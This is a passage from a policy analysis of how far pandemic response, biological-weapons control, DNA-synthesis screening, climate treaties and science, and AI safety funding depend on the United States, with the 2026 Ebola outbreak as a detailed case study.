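Health workers have to find an outbreak while it is still small, whereas surveys can count deaths years later. The steps from finding the first patient to making a vaccine need different people and equipment, and the American share of the work varies widely between them.

### From the first patient to the vaccine

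Detection begins when a nurse notices an unusual series of deaths and has somebody to report it to. Detection is close to a weakest-link good, because a virus can spread from any district that nobody is watching. Foreign governments can pay for this work but can't do it themselves. By 2024 the United States had health-security partnerships with about 50 countries, and its HIV and malaria programmes employed many of the people who first see feverish patients.

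A laboratory then has to identify the cause. For an unfamiliar pathogen this is a best-shot good, because one correct diagnosis is enough. The CDC's laboratories in Atlanta are among the best. Sharing the result depends on each government's willingness to send samples and genetic sequences abroad. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the American medical research agency, runs GenBank, one of the main databases of genetic sequences. European and Japanese databases exchange records with it daily, so the world would keep most of the existing data if GenBank closed.

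The oldest system of this kind is the WHO's flu network, set up in 1952. Laboratories in about 130 countries send it samples, and seven collaborating centres analyse them. Experts use the results to recommend vaccine strains twice a year. Two of the centres are in the United States, one at the CDC and one at a hospital in Memphis that specialises in animal flu. Losing both would slow the network, but the other five could continue. The United States also depends on the network, because its vaccine makers rely on samples that other countries collect. CDC scientists joined the February 2025 strain meeting by video, weeks after the administration had told them to stop working with the WHO.

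Emergency teams trace contacts, treat patients and bury the dead safely. Each extra trained person helps, as with a summation good. But an outbreak keeps growing if teams miss too many contacts, so tracing also has something like a threshold.

Vaccine discovery is the clearest best-shot good, and the United States was usually the largest contributor to it. During the COVID-19 pandemic it spent well over $10 billion on vaccines, mainly through the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), which pays companies to develop and supply medical products for emergencies. Moderna, an American company, gave a volunteer the first dose of its vaccine 65 days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. The vaccine used mRNA, which instructs the body's cells to make a harmless piece of the virus.

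In May 2025, the US health department (HHS) cancelled an award of about $590 million to Moderna for a vaccine against flu strains that might cause a pandemic. In August it began winding down 22 mRNA projects worth nearly $500 million. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, argued that mRNA vaccines protect poorly against infections of the upper airways. Their protection against infection fades within months, but they greatly reduced severe illness and death from COVID-19. They are also faster to make than flu vaccine grown in hens' eggs, which takes about six months. In December 2025 the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), an international fund for vaccines against epidemic diseases, offered Moderna up to $54 million for a late-stage trial of the flu vaccine, less than a tenth of what HHS had withdrawn.

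HHS had also announced in March 2025 that it would cut about 2,400 jobs at the CDC, and it began sending layoff notices on 1 April. It sent more in October but withdrew some within days, including those to officers who investigate outbreaks. The NIH closed a laboratory in Frederick, Maryland, built for work on diseases such as Ebola. The laboratory was still closed in May 2026, according to a Guardian report relayed in Attack of the Fanboy's *Professor Kavanagh watched US aid to the DRC fall* (2026).

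### Ebola in 2026: who found it, and why so late

On 5 May 2026 the WHO received an alert about an unknown illness in Mongbwalu, a mining area in Ituri province in the north-eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo, where four health workers had died within four days. The provincial laboratory tested 20 samples with the standard Ebola kit, and all were negative. The national laboratory in Kinshasa retested samples and confirmed Ebola in eight on 15 May. Sequencing identified the Bundibugyo species, which the standard kit misses and which has no licensed vaccine (WHO, 2026). Uganda's own laboratory confirmed an imported case the same day.

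Congolese and Ugandan scientists diagnosed the Bundibugyo Ebola outbreak in laboratories that American agencies had worked with for decades. But the outbreak was already large. Officials announced 246 suspected cases, five times as many as when the West African outbreak was announced in 2014 (Think Global Health, *Charting Ebola Responses*, 2026). Sequencing later suggested that the virus had been circulating since mid-February (The Independent Panel, *We Are Losing the Fight Against the Bundibugyo Ebola Outbreak*, 2026). That was about eleven weeks before the alert, and confirmation took another ten days.

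Delay matters because cases multiply. Assuming cases doubled every two weeks, finding the outbreak four weeks earlier would have left responders with about 60 cases instead of 246.

Critics of the administration blame part of the delay on American cuts. American aid to the country fell from $1.4 billion in 2024 to $451 million in 2025, according to the ONE Campaign, an advocacy group quoted in Semafor's *Ebola outbreak prompts scrutiny of Trump cuts* (2026). The International Rescue Committee, which works in the area, thinks the cuts weakened surveillance and delayed detection (Kent and Hansler, *US funding cuts have hampered response to the deadly Ebola crisis*, 2026). Enrich, a former USAID official, testified that staff were told in 2025 to give less priority to Ebola and to disease monitoring. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *The Ebola Outbreak Is a Test of International Health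 Cooperation* adds that aid groups laid off community health workers as a result.

The State Department denies all this. A senior official told reporters that USAID had had no person or programme in the region that would have detected the outbreak. The aid groups lost money and the department is defending its record, so neither is a neutral source. A list of the clinics and surveillance staff working in Ituri before and after the cuts would be better evidence than either account.

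An often-quoted fall in American spending on Ebola, from about $23 million in 2021 to $186,000 in 2025, is weak evidence in this argument because 2021 came soon after a very large outbreak and spending would have fallen anyway. The figures are estimates by the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, reported in Perfil's *El brote mortal de ébola en África expone el vacío*.

American health funding for the Democratic Republic of the Congo was $166 million in the 2025 budget year, slightly more than the $146 million in 2018, the year of the previous big Ebola outbreak (KFF, *Comparing U.S. Ebola Outbreak Response Capabilities and Practices Over Time*, 2026). Most of the fall in aid was therefore probably in humanitarian and other programmes. These cuts could still have delayed detection, because Ituri has more than 270,000 displaced people, and aid groups often run the clinics they use.

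Other outbreaks suggest that the cuts were not the only cause. The West African epidemic also spread unnoticed for about three months from December 2013, when USAID was at full strength but had little presence in the affected countries. In September 2025, two months after USAID stopped delivering aid, Congolese authorities declared an outbreak in Kasai province and ended it within three months, after 64 cases. However, that outbreak involved the common Zaire species, for which both the test and a vaccine work, and Kasai had no war like the one in Ituri.

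Several causes of the delay in 2026 had nothing to do with the United States. Medical staff did not at first send samples on after the negative tests, according to a Reuters report carried by Chronicle.lu, *Ebola likely circulating in Congo for 2 months*. Fighting held up investigators and samples, and malaria and flu-like illnesses made the early cases harder to recognise. American cuts may well account for some of the eleven weeks before the alert, but they can hardly explain the ten days after it.

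### How fast the response was, and who provided it

Once Congo had confirmed the outbreak, the response started faster than in the two previous large outbreaks. Most of the figures below come from KFF's comparison, and the latest case count, up to 2 December, is from WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026).

| | West Africa, 2014–16 | DR Congo, 2018–20 | DR Congo, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
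| From first confirmation to the WHO declaring an international emergency | about 140 days | almost a year | 2 days |
| From first confirmation to the CDC opening its emergency centre | 110 days | 10 months | 2 days |
| From first confirmation to trials of treatments | about 12 months | about 3 months | about 2 months |
| American share of donor money | 41% | 34% | 41% of pledges by June |
| Cases | 28,610 | 3,470 | 12,550 confirmed so far |

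The United States promised more money early in the 2026 Ebola outbreak than in either earlier outbreak. It pledged $375 million within two months, whereas it provided $21 million in the first six months of the West African outbreak. By August it had announced more than $512 million, and the U.S. Department of State's *Ebola Response Update* (2026) described the country as the largest contributor. The White House also asked Congress for $1.4 billion in emergency funds in June.

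African officials and aid groups told reporters that they could not trace the American money for the Ebola response, according to Health Policy Watch's *US Support for Ebola Response is Unclear Amid Opaque Funds Disbursement*. The money does not appear on the tracker that the WHO shares with Africa CDC, the African Union's health agency. Other donors were slow to pay too. Less than 10% of the $910 million pledged had arrived by mid-June, according to Reuters' *Ebola response received less than 10% of pledges, Africa CDC says* (2026). By 23 August, the tracker showed that $333 million of the $1.3 billion pledged had been paid.

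Donors' choices fit the theory of public goods fairly closely. Research and access to medical products, the best-shot part, had received $80 million against a budget of $68 million. Treatment of patients had received $753,200 of its $66.5 million budget, about 1%. Infection control and safe burials had less than half of what they needed. The tracker is incomplete, and some of the American money missing from it may have paid for treatment. But a vaccine is also useful to donors at home, while a treatment bed in Ituri mainly helps the patient in it and slows the epidemic only if enough other beds are built.

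Most of the staff responding to the Ebola outbreak were African. By November, responders had trained more than 17,000 community health workers, opened 104 treatment and transit centres, and increased the number of laboratories from two to more than two dozen, according to allAfrica's *Six Months On, Accessing Hard-to-Reach Communities Key to Halting Ebola Outbreak* (2026). The WHO directs the technical work and leads the regional support team jointly with Africa CDC. In July, the US CDC had 23 field staff in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and more than 100 in Uganda. By the end of the West African outbreak, the United States had sent over 3,500 people there, many of them from the military. In 2019, though, the US CDC had only 17 staff in Kinshasa and Goma, because the area was dangerous then too.

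For the first time in an Ebola outbreak, the United States was not formally coordinating with the WHO, and Health Policy Watch's sources complained that Washington had told American experts not to deal with WHO officials. But some cooperation has continued, and the regional response plan names the CDC as a joint leader for surveillance and laboratories.

The epidemic is still growing. It had killed 6,209 people by 2 December, and health teams were following up 79% to 84% of known contacts each week, against a target of 95%. Only 15% of new patients were on lists of known contacts, according to Reuters' *Congo’s Ebola cases exceed 12,000 as responders struggle to contain outbreak*, so most chains of infection go undetected. Armed attacks and late pay for health workers explain much of the gap in contact tracing. More American staff would probably have helped in the laboratories and with logistics,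 but they could not have worked freely in a war zone. Uganda, which was at peace and found its imported cases quickly, ended its outbreak in July after 20 cases, according to Infokava's *Ebola in Congo kills more than 6,000* (2026).

Other donors have taken on some of the cost. The World Bank has committed $427 million in grants and cheap loans, including money it had already planned to spend, according to Tin Tức's *Ngân hàng Thế giới viện trợ 93 triệu USD* (2026). A new plan running to May 2027 needs $1.576 billion (Yeni Şafak, *Democratic Republic of Congo's confirmed Ebola cases top 12,000*, 2026), about three times the cost of the previous plan.

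The United States no longer led vaccine development alone, but it still contributed. CEPI backed four candidates. The first to reach volunteers began trials in Oxford on 13 July, and the second, an mRNA vaccine from Moderna, began trials in Canada on 3 August. The United States gave CEPI $50 million for this work, and BARDA supplied an experimental antibody treatment. In late October BARDA awarded the non-profit IAVI $36 million, in a contract worth up to $99 million, for a single-dose vaccine (S K, 2026, *Research Organization IAVI Receives US Funding for Ebola Vaccine Development*). The lack of a marketed vaccine for the Bundibugyo species predates the US cuts, having persisted through four presidencies since scientists identified the species in 2007.

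Americans' own protection also depends on controlling outbreaks abroad. In *Assessment of Risk to the U.S. Population from the Ebola Disease Outbreak* (2026), the CDC judged the risk to Americans to be low, but thought that keeping it low would require enough resources to control the outbreak in Congo.

### The Health Regulations and the Pandemic Agreement

The International Health Regulations, last rewritten in 2005, require governments to tell the WHO about dangerous outbreaks. In 2024 members amended them, partly to add a higher level of alarm called a "pandemic emergency". The United States rejected the amendments in July 2025, arguing that they threatened its sovereignty, though they give the WHO no power to order lockdowns. The amendments took effect for most other countries that September. The 2005 rules include no penalty for countries that report late, so the US rejection may do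 little practical harm as long as the CDC keeps sharing what it finds.

The World Health Assembly adopted a separate treaty, the Pandemic Agreement, in May 2025 by 124 votes to none, with 11 abstentions. The United States had left the talks four months earlier. Countries cannot sign the agreement until they finish an annex on "pathogen access and benefit-sharing". Under the annex, countries would quickly share samples and sequences of dangerous pathogens, and in return companies that use them would set aside some of the vaccines and medicines they make. The agreement's target in a pandemic is 20% of production, at least half of it donated.

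Poorer countries want companies to sign binding contracts before they get access. Richer countries want to allow anonymous use of sequences, which would make it impossible to know who owes anything, as Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* explained after the July 2026 round. Negotiators are also discussing whether to leave out influenza, according to Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*. Influenza has had its own sharing arrangement since 2011. After another round in November, members again promised to finish in time for the May 2027 assembly, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

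This deadlock is between poorer countries and the rich ones that stayed, and the American exit is not its main cause. The negotiators had already missed their original deadline of May 2024 while the United States was still taking part. But the exit makes the exchange less attractive, because many of the largest drug companies are American and their government will not require them to take part. The United States is also obtaining samples through its own health agreements with individual governments. A country that has promised it samples in return for money for clinics has less to bargain with in Geneva.

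### Biological weapons

Protection against deliberate epidemics relies on a much smaller institution. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, and nearly 190 have joined. The philosopher Toby Ord pointed out in *The Precipice* (2020) that the convention's annual budget of $1.4 million was smaller than that of an average McDonald's restaurant. Its support unit had three staff for most of its existence and now has four, while the body that enforces the ban on chemical weapons has about 500.

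American dues to the Biological Weapons Convention are very small, and other members could replace them at once. The convention depends more on the United States for information, because it has no inspectors. A state that suspects cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may have a veto. The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then ran a huge secret weapons programme, which Western governments understood only after scientists defected from 1989 onwards. Exposing a violation today would still fall largely to national intelligence agencies, above all the American ones. The United States also paid to dismantle a Soviet anthrax factory in Kazakhstan and to secure other laboratories.

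Members of the Biological Weapons Convention spent six years negotiating a system of declarations and visits, but the Bush administration rejected the draft in 2001. It argued that inspectors could not catch a determined cheat, because the same equipment makes vaccines and weapons, and that visits would expose American drug companies' secrets. The first objection is serious, but supporters reply that even imperfect inspections make cheating harder and let honest states show that they comply. Later administrations did not revive the draft. In September 2025 Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system, but he did not explain how it would work. Any new mechanism needs consensus, so Russia or another member could block it even if the United States fully supported it.

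### Oversight of synthetic DNA

Laboratories order custom-made DNA from commercial suppliers, many of which voluntarily check both the order and the customer for signs of danger, though no treaty requires it. One careless supplier can undermine this screening, because a customer refused by one company can try another. The United States has influence as a buyer. In 2024 the Biden administration decided that researchers with federal grants should buy only from suppliers that screen, which gave foreign companies a reason to do so too.

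In May 2025 Trump ordered his officials to replace that policy within 90 days with a stricter, enforceable one. They missed the deadline, which left suppliers unsure which rules applied. Britain had issued voluntary guidance in 2024, and in December 2025 the European Commission proposed legal requirements for companies selling in the EU. If the EU adopts them, suppliers selling there will have to screen regardless of US policy.

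## How far do climate treaties, climate finance and climate science depend on the United States?

Limiting climate change is a summation good, meaning that the result depends on all countries' greenhouse gas emissions added together. The United States therefore affects it most directly through its own emissions, which are roughly a tenth of the world total each year and larger than any other country's except China's. Treaties, finance and shared science matter because they influence the other nine-tenths. American support for these ranged from about €9 million a year for the climate convention's secretariat to more than $11 billion a year in public climate finance. Some of the smaller contributions are the hardest to replace.

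### Two treaties and two exits

The climate convention requires its members to report their emissions, and the richer ones to help poorer ones pay for climate action. The Paris Agreement adds national targets, which countries renew every five years. Since 27 January 2026 the United States has been in the convention but outside Paris. It must pay dues and report its emissions until its exit from the convention takes effect on 27 February 2027. Carbon Brief's *What Trump’s US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean* (2026) explains that a state that leaves the convention also leaves the agreements made under it, including Paris.

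The United States no longer supplies either. Paul Watkinson, a veteran French negotiator, told Carbon Brief that the formal exit would not change what the United States was likely to do. After February, it can still attend the talks as an observer, but with less influence.

The United States owes the UNFCCC secretariat only about €9 million a year in dues, which Michael Bloomberg and other philanthropists have promised to cover. ThePrint reported that members had agreed a core budget of €81.5 million for 2026–27, with 22% assigned to the United States and 20% to China, whose share was previously 15%. Late payment by other governments is a bigger problem. By 15 May 2026 the secretariat had received only €16.8 million of the €41.1 million due on 1 January, according to the UNFCCC (2026), and 148 members still owed money. Even if the United States had paid nothing, the other members owed about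 €15 million.

### Who may leave, and who may return

American lawyers disagree about whether Trump could take the country out of the convention by himself. The Senate approved the treaty unanimously in 1992. The Constitution requires a two-thirds Senate vote to join a treaty but has no rule for leaving one. In 1979 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to President Carter's decision to end a defence treaty with Taiwan. Four of the nine justices thought the question belonged to politicians and a fifth thought the case had come too early, so there was no majority on whether courts can rule on it.

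According to a legal analysis in Just Security, the mainstream view is that a president may withdraw from a treaty alone. Sue Biniaz, a former American negotiator who helped write the Paris Agreement, agrees, citing long practice. The Center for Biological Diversity, an environmental group, calls the exit "lawless". Congress could try to forbid such exits, as it did for NATO in a defence law for 2024, but Biniaz thinks this is politically unlikely for the climate convention.

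It is also unclear how a later president could rejoin the convention and the Paris Agreement. Jean Galbraith, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that the Senate's 1992 consent to the convention still holds. If so, a president could notify the UN without a new Senate vote, and the convention would apply to the United States 90 days later. The country could then rejoin Paris, which takes another 30 days. A president who took office on 20 January 2029 and acted at once could be back in both by about 20 May.

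Oona Hathaway of Yale Law School supports this view and notes that the United States rejoined the International Labour Organization and UNESCO without a new Senate vote. Those precedents are imperfect because Congress had approved membership of both by joint resolution, which doesn't need two-thirds of the Senate. Joanna Depledge, who studies climate negotiations at Cambridge, thinks a new Senate vote is necessary, so there is "no way back now". Nobody has tested either view in court. If Depledge is right, the United States could stay outside for decades, although a future president could still cut emissions under American law.

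### Finance: large promises, smaller payments

By the Biden administration's count, American public climate finance for poorer countries rose from about $1.5 billion in the 2021 budget year to more than $11 billion in 2024. The money included USAID grants, loans from the government's development bank and payments to international funds. The United States has the largest economy of any donor, but Japan, Germany and France each reported giving more for most of the past decade. Poorer countries lost a donor that had only recently begun to give on this scale, though Niklas Höhne of Germany's NewClimate Institute said in América TeVé's *Conferencia buscará hallar las causas de la crisis climática y cómo enfrentarla* (2026) that the largest contributor had left and nobody could replace it.

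Presidents Obama and Biden each pledged $3 billion to the Green Climate Fund, but the United States paid only $1 billion under each of them. The Trump administration cancelled the remaining $4 billion in early 2025, then gave up the American seat on the fund's board in January 2026. Biden's pledge was nearly a quarter of what donors had promised for 2024–27, but Congress had never approved the money, so the fund might not have received it under Biden either.

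The United States also left the board of the newer loss and damage fund, which helps countries recover from climate disasters. The US had pledged only $17.5 million. By November 2026 the fund had received 176 requests totalling $2.8 billion, according to Daily Sabah's *COP31 adopts 46 climate decisions as Türkiye secures $26B*.

Other rich countries have not made up the difference. At COP30, the 2025 climate summit in Brazil, poorer countries wanted money for adapting to climate change to triple by 2030. The summit set the date at 2035 instead, and the increase will count towards the $300 billion a year that rich countries had already promised (Ferris, *A lack of leadership proved to be the ultimate stumbling block*). A year later, at COP31 in Türkiye, governments could not agree on the starting figure to triple. The Adaptation Fund, which pays for adaptation projects, raised $50 million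 there, a sixth of its yearly target (Grist, *How COP31 became climate diplomacy's 'darkest moment'*).

The American withdrawal explains only part of this. Former Irish president Mary Robinson complained in Prospect's *War and US absence weigh on failed COP31 climate talks* that the EU cared more about raising its defence budget than about climate finance. Türkiye and Australia, which ran the summit, made no substantial pledges.

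### The climate panel

The IPCC has no treaty to leave, and any member of the UN or the World Meteorological Organization may take part, so a country withdraws by not participating. American officials have missed its plenary meetings since March 2025. Carbon Brief calculates that the United States has provided about 30% of all voluntary contributions in the panel's history, or $67 million, more than four times as much as the EU, the next-largest direct contributor. The United States gave nothing in 2025. When the first Trump administration cut its contribution in 2017, other countries paid more. They look less likely to do so this time, because the panel warned in October 2025 that yearly contributions were declining faster.

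The panel also lost staff when NASA ended the contract for the support unit of the working group on cutting emissions. The agency abolished the post of NASA's chief scientist, Kate Calvin, who was one of the group's two chairs. The US government nominated no authors for the panel's current, seventh round of reports, but other bodies did, and Carbon Brief counted 55 authors from American institutions, about 8% of the total. Governments usually pay their authors' travel costs, but American universities and foundations are raising the money for the American authors.

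American officials will have no say in the wording of the IPCC's summaries, but a dispute over the timetable is a bigger threat to its seventh round of reports. Some governments want the reports ready for the 2028 review of progress under the Paris Agreement, while others, including India and Saudi Arabia, have resisted. The dispute began in 2024, when the United States was still taking part, and COP31 failed to resolve it.

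### Ocean, air and ice records

A gap in a climate record is permanent because past conditions can't be measured later. About 4,000 Argo floats drift through the world's oceans, sinking to 2,000 metres and surfacing every ten days to transmit temperature and salinity readings. About thirty countries take part, but the United States supplies about half the floats, mostly with money from NOAA, its ocean and weather agency. A float lasts around five years. If the United States stopped deploying them, the network would lose about 400 floats a year and be half its size in five years.

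NOAA's laboratory in Colorado also keeps the World Meteorological Organization's reference gases, which stations around the world use to calibrate their carbon dioxide instruments. Without a common reference, a difference between readings in Hawaii and Tasmania might come from the instruments rather than the air. This work costs very little. As with the invented Outbreak Laboratory Service, another country could take it over but would need years to reach the same accuracy.

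In its 2026 budget proposal, the administration asked Congress to close NOAA's research office, which pays for much of this work, and to end many NASA missions that observe the Earth. Congress rejected most of these cuts in January 2026. Agencies stopped some other work without waiting for Congress.

| Record | What American officials did | What exists elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Ocean temperature from Argo floats | Proposed closing the office that pays for American floats; Congress refused | Other countries supply half the floats, and France holds a full copy of the data |
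| Carbon dioxide at Mauna Loa, Hawaii | Proposed closing the laboratory that measures it; Congress refused | The Scripps Institution of Oceanography runs its own record at the same site, begun in 1958 |
| Carbon dioxide measured from orbit | Asked NASA staff in 2025 to plan for ending two missions | Japan has similar satellites |
| Polar sea ice | Announced an end to military satellite data in mid-2025, then postponed it to September 2026 | A Japanese satellite carries a similar sensor |
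| American disasters costing over $1 billion | Stopped updating the list in May 2025 | Climate Central, a non-profit group, revived it |
| National climate assessments | Dismissed the next report's authors and took past reports off the official website | Libraries and researchers keep copies |

An American charity could take over a list of disasters within months, because publishing one takes a few people and a website. Launching a satellite would be harder for a charity. Japan's satellites cover part of the loss, but scientists like to run two instruments at once so that they can check one against the other before the older one fails.

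Climate models are easier to replace. Around fifty groups worldwide run the same standard experiments and compare results, so losing one centre removes one estimate among many. The National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR) in Colorado matters more than most centres because universities in many countries download and run its model. In December 2025 Russell Vought, the White House budget director, announced that the government would break NCAR up. Universities would still have the code, but somebody would have to keep improving it.

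Outside estimates of American emissions also depend on US government data. Robbie Andrew, of the Norwegian climate institute CICERO, told Carbon Brief that these estimates can come close to the official figure for carbon dioxide as long as the US Energy Information Administration keeps publishing fuel data. Emissions from farming and forests, and emissions of other gases, are much harder to estimate.

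### Did other countries follow?

No other country has left either treaty. Iran, Libya and Yemen are the only others outside Paris, according to The Independent's *Trump officially pulls US out of landmark Paris climate agreement*. The Brussels Times' *US leaves Paris climate agreement again, despite being world's 2nd largest emitter* (2026) notes that Argentina has stayed in under Javier Milei, a Trump ally.

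It is harder to tell whether governments are doing less. Only 60 countries, with 63% of world emissions, had submitted or announced targets for 2035 by September 2025, and no member of the G20 group of large economies had strengthened its 2030 target (Mail & Guardian's *Off target* (2025)). Canada loosened its rules to encourage oil drilling in Alberta (Dinakar's *Kicking climate can down the road amid fears of another weak summit* (2025)). But the research group Climate Action Tracker found in November 2026 that progress had stalled for five years running (Common Dreams' *World Barreling Toward 'Irrecoverable Overshoot of 1.5°C,' Report Warns During COP31* (2026)), so the stall began well before Trump's return.

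The clearest case of American influence over other governments was its pressure on members of the International Maritime Organization, which the United States has not left. In 2025 the organization was about to adopt measures to cut emissions from shipping. Carbon Brief reports that the Trump administration threatened supporters of the measures with tariffs and their negotiators with the loss of visas, and that members postponed the decision.

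### Two summits without an American delegation

COP30 was the first summit in thirty years of UN climate talks to which the US government sent nobody. More than 80 countries wanted a plan for moving away from fossil fuels, but the final text omitted it. Matt McDonald, a political scientist at the University of Queensland, thought the American absence had relieved some governments at first and then "emboldened" oil states such as Russia and Saudi Arabia (Mother Jones, *Can the world address climate change without the US?*, 2025). Brazil, the host, instead offered voluntary "roadmaps" outside the formal UN process, according to Carbon Brief's *COP30 key outcomes agreed at the UN climate talks in Belem*.

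COP31 went worse, ending in November 2026 nearly 50 hours late and, for the first time since 2009, without the political statement that normally closes a summit. Saudi Arabia refused any mention of fossil fuels, while the EU and many vulnerable countries insisted on one. Several negotiators told Reuters that the Saudi position was stronger because the United States was not actively engaged and Washington and Beijing were not coordinating as they usually do (MarineLink's *Saudi Arabia's Fossil Fuel Stance at Center of COP31 Collapse*). James Fletcher, who led the Caribbean group, said no party had "sufficient gravitas" to bring the two sides together.

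Their explanation is plausible, but it depends on which American government would have attended. A delegation sent by Trump would probably have sided with Saudi Arabia. In 2018 his first administration joined Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait in refusing to "welcome" an IPCC report. Jake Schmidt of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, expected better results without Trump's negotiators. The summit lacked an American government that wanted a deal, like the one at Glasgow in 2021, whose surprise agreement with China helped to save the talks. Such a government would not have guaranteed success, since the 2009 summit failed even though Barack Obama attended. Many delegations also blamed the Turkish and Australian hosts for running COP31 badly.

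The summit did adopt 46 narrower decisions, including one that moved the Adaptation Fund under the Paris Agreement. This outcome fits both Keohane's argument that established institutions can outlast their sponsor and his warning that new agreements are hard to organise. It counts against the prediction by WRI, an American research institute, in its statement *The United States Withdraws from the UNFCCC* (2026) that climate diplomacy "will not falter".

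### How much warming does American policy add?

The usual estimate is that the American exit from the Paris Agreement adds about 0.1°C of warming by 2100. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) publishes a yearly report that compares warming under present policies with warming if governments also keep their pledges. The 2026 edition projects 2.8°C under present policies, the same as the year before, and 2.6°C if governments keep their pledges, up from 2.3–2.5°C in the 2025 edition. UNEP attributes the increase to the American exit and to revised estimates of past emissions.

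Much of that change comes from UNEP replacing the American pledge with current American policies in its projection, as Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) explains. The Trump administration never intended to keep the pledge, which Biden had made, so the replacement makes the projection more realistic without changing anyone's emissions. In a similar exercise, Climate Action Tracker got a change of 0.06–0.07°C (*Warming Projections Global Update*, 2025).

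A rough check is possible with two other UNEP figures. In 2025 it estimated that the rest of the world would have to cut an extra 2 billion tonnes a year to make up for higher American emissions (Qazinform's *World ‘very likely’ to exceed 1.5C climate goal in next decade*). It also estimates that every 200 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide adds about 0.1°C. If the extra emissions are all carbon dioxide and continue from 2026 to 2100:

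- Extra emissions: 2 billion tonnes × 75 years = 150 billion tonnes
- Extra warming: 150 ÷ 200 × 0.1°C ≈ 0.075°C

If a later government returned emissions to their earlier path after ten years, the extra emissions would total 20 billion tonnes and add about 0.01°C of warming. The commonly cited estimate of 0.1°C therefore depends on American policy staying much as it is for the rest of the century.

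The estimate also leaves out any effect on other countries. Johan Rockström, who directs a German climate institute, told the Associated Press that the true American effect is probably larger because other governments do less when the biggest historical polluter does little (Los Angeles Times' *U.S. is a big reason for the world losing ground* (2026)). The rest of the world emits about 52 billion tonnes a year, so a 4% increase prompted by the American example would double the extra warming. UNEP's figures for 2025 show no sign of this yet. Every other G20 economy either cut its emissions or slowed their growth, while American emissions rose by 133 million tonnes.

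UNEP attributes that rise to growing demand for electricity and a return to coal. Policy accounts for part of it, since the administration ordered coal plants to stay open past their planned closing dates, but demand would have grown anyway. The administration also ended tax credits for wind and solar projects, according to Scripps News' *UN report calls out US emissions* (2026). That is likely to matter more in later years, when the projects it prevented would have been producing power.

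### Do cheap solar panels matter more than membership?

Many people in the field now think that prices drive the shift to clean energy more than treaties do. Solar capacity has grown seven times faster than forecasters expected when governments adopted the Paris Agreement. Clean electricity met all the growth in world power demand in 2025 (LBC's *World faces ‘irrecoverable overshoot’ on warming without rapid action*). Chris Dodwell of Impax Asset Management, a British investment firm, said investors no longer worry about how summit decisions will affect them (The Korea Times' *Can climate diplomacy build on collapse of COP31?* (2026)). Depledge thinks an American exit ten years ago would have been a serious threat but that the treaties have since "done their job".

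China makes most of the clean energy equipment. Lauri Myllyvirta, an analyst at a research centre in Helsinki, estimates that its exports in 2025 will cut developing countries' carbon dioxide emissions by 257 million tonnes a year once installed. That is nearly twice the increase in American emissions in 2025. At the same rate, eight years of exports would offset the 2 billion tonnes a year that UNEP expected American policy to add. The calculation assumes that buyers install all the equipment and that it replaces fossil fuels, but in a fast-growing country some of it will add to the power supply instead.

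World emissions have not clearly begun to fall, despite these prices. They were 58.4 billion tonnes in 2025, almost the same as in 2024. UNEP calculates that they must fall by 18% by 2030 to keep peak warming to 1.7–1.8°C. Fossil emissions may drop by 0.4% in 2026, but LBC reports that this is partly because the war with Iran disrupted oil shipments.

Cheap solar panels also do little to reduce deforestation, methane from livestock or the cost of sea walls in poor countries. UNEP's path for bringing warming back to 1.5°C requires removing about 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air this century, about eight years of current emissions. Hardly anyone can remove carbon at a profit, so governments would have to agree on who pays for it.

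## How far do AI safety research and AI governance depend on the United States?

American companies build most of the world's most capable AI systems, so work on making those systems safe depends heavily on them. It also depends heavily on American donors and universities, but much less on the American government, which spends very little on it. The government matters more for its power to decide who may use the models and the chips behind them, and to obstruct rules made elsewhere.

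### Companies, chips and researchers

Stanford University's *AI Index* for 2025 counted 40 notable AI models from American organisations in 2024, 15 from China and 3 from Europe. Even Google DeepMind, which is based in London, belongs to an American company. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2025 that about three-quarters of the computing power in the large AI clusters it tracked was in the United States and about 15% in China. It tracked only a minority of the world's clusters, so these shares are approximate.

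Nvidia, an American company, designs most AI chips, although a Taiwanese company makes them with Dutch machines. American export rules determine who may buy them. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described Nvidia's second-tier H200 as the most advanced chip that China could buy under licence, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department also tightened limits on Chinese customers who rent computing power in data centres abroad, so federal control extends to machines outside the United States.

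Far fewer people work on AI safety than on building AI models. Stephen McAleese estimated in 2025 that about 600 people worked full time on technical AI safety and another 500 on policy and related work, though his count depends on judgements about who qualifies. The main centres are the San Francisco Bay Area and London, with a smaller one in Montreal, but nobody publishes a reliable breakdown by country.

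The laboratories pay their own safety teams and don't publish what they spend. Outside them, the largest private funder is Coefficient Giving, an American organisation formerly called Open Philanthropy. Most of its money comes from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In 2025 it offered $40 million for technical safety research in a single call for proposals. In 2023 the National Science Foundation, the main American funder of basic science, ran a $20 million programme on safe learning systems, partly with Open Philanthropy's money. Independent safety research would probably suffer more if Coefficient Giving stopped funding it than if every federal grant programme in the field closed.

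Researchers also need access to the models. Some developers, including several Chinese companies, publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Anyone with enough computing power can study those models. The strongest American models are mostly closed, so outsiders see only what the company allows.

### The federal testing centre

The Biden administration founded the US AI Safety Institute in 2023 inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops technical standards. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, after Trump told officials to stop using the words "artificial intelligence".

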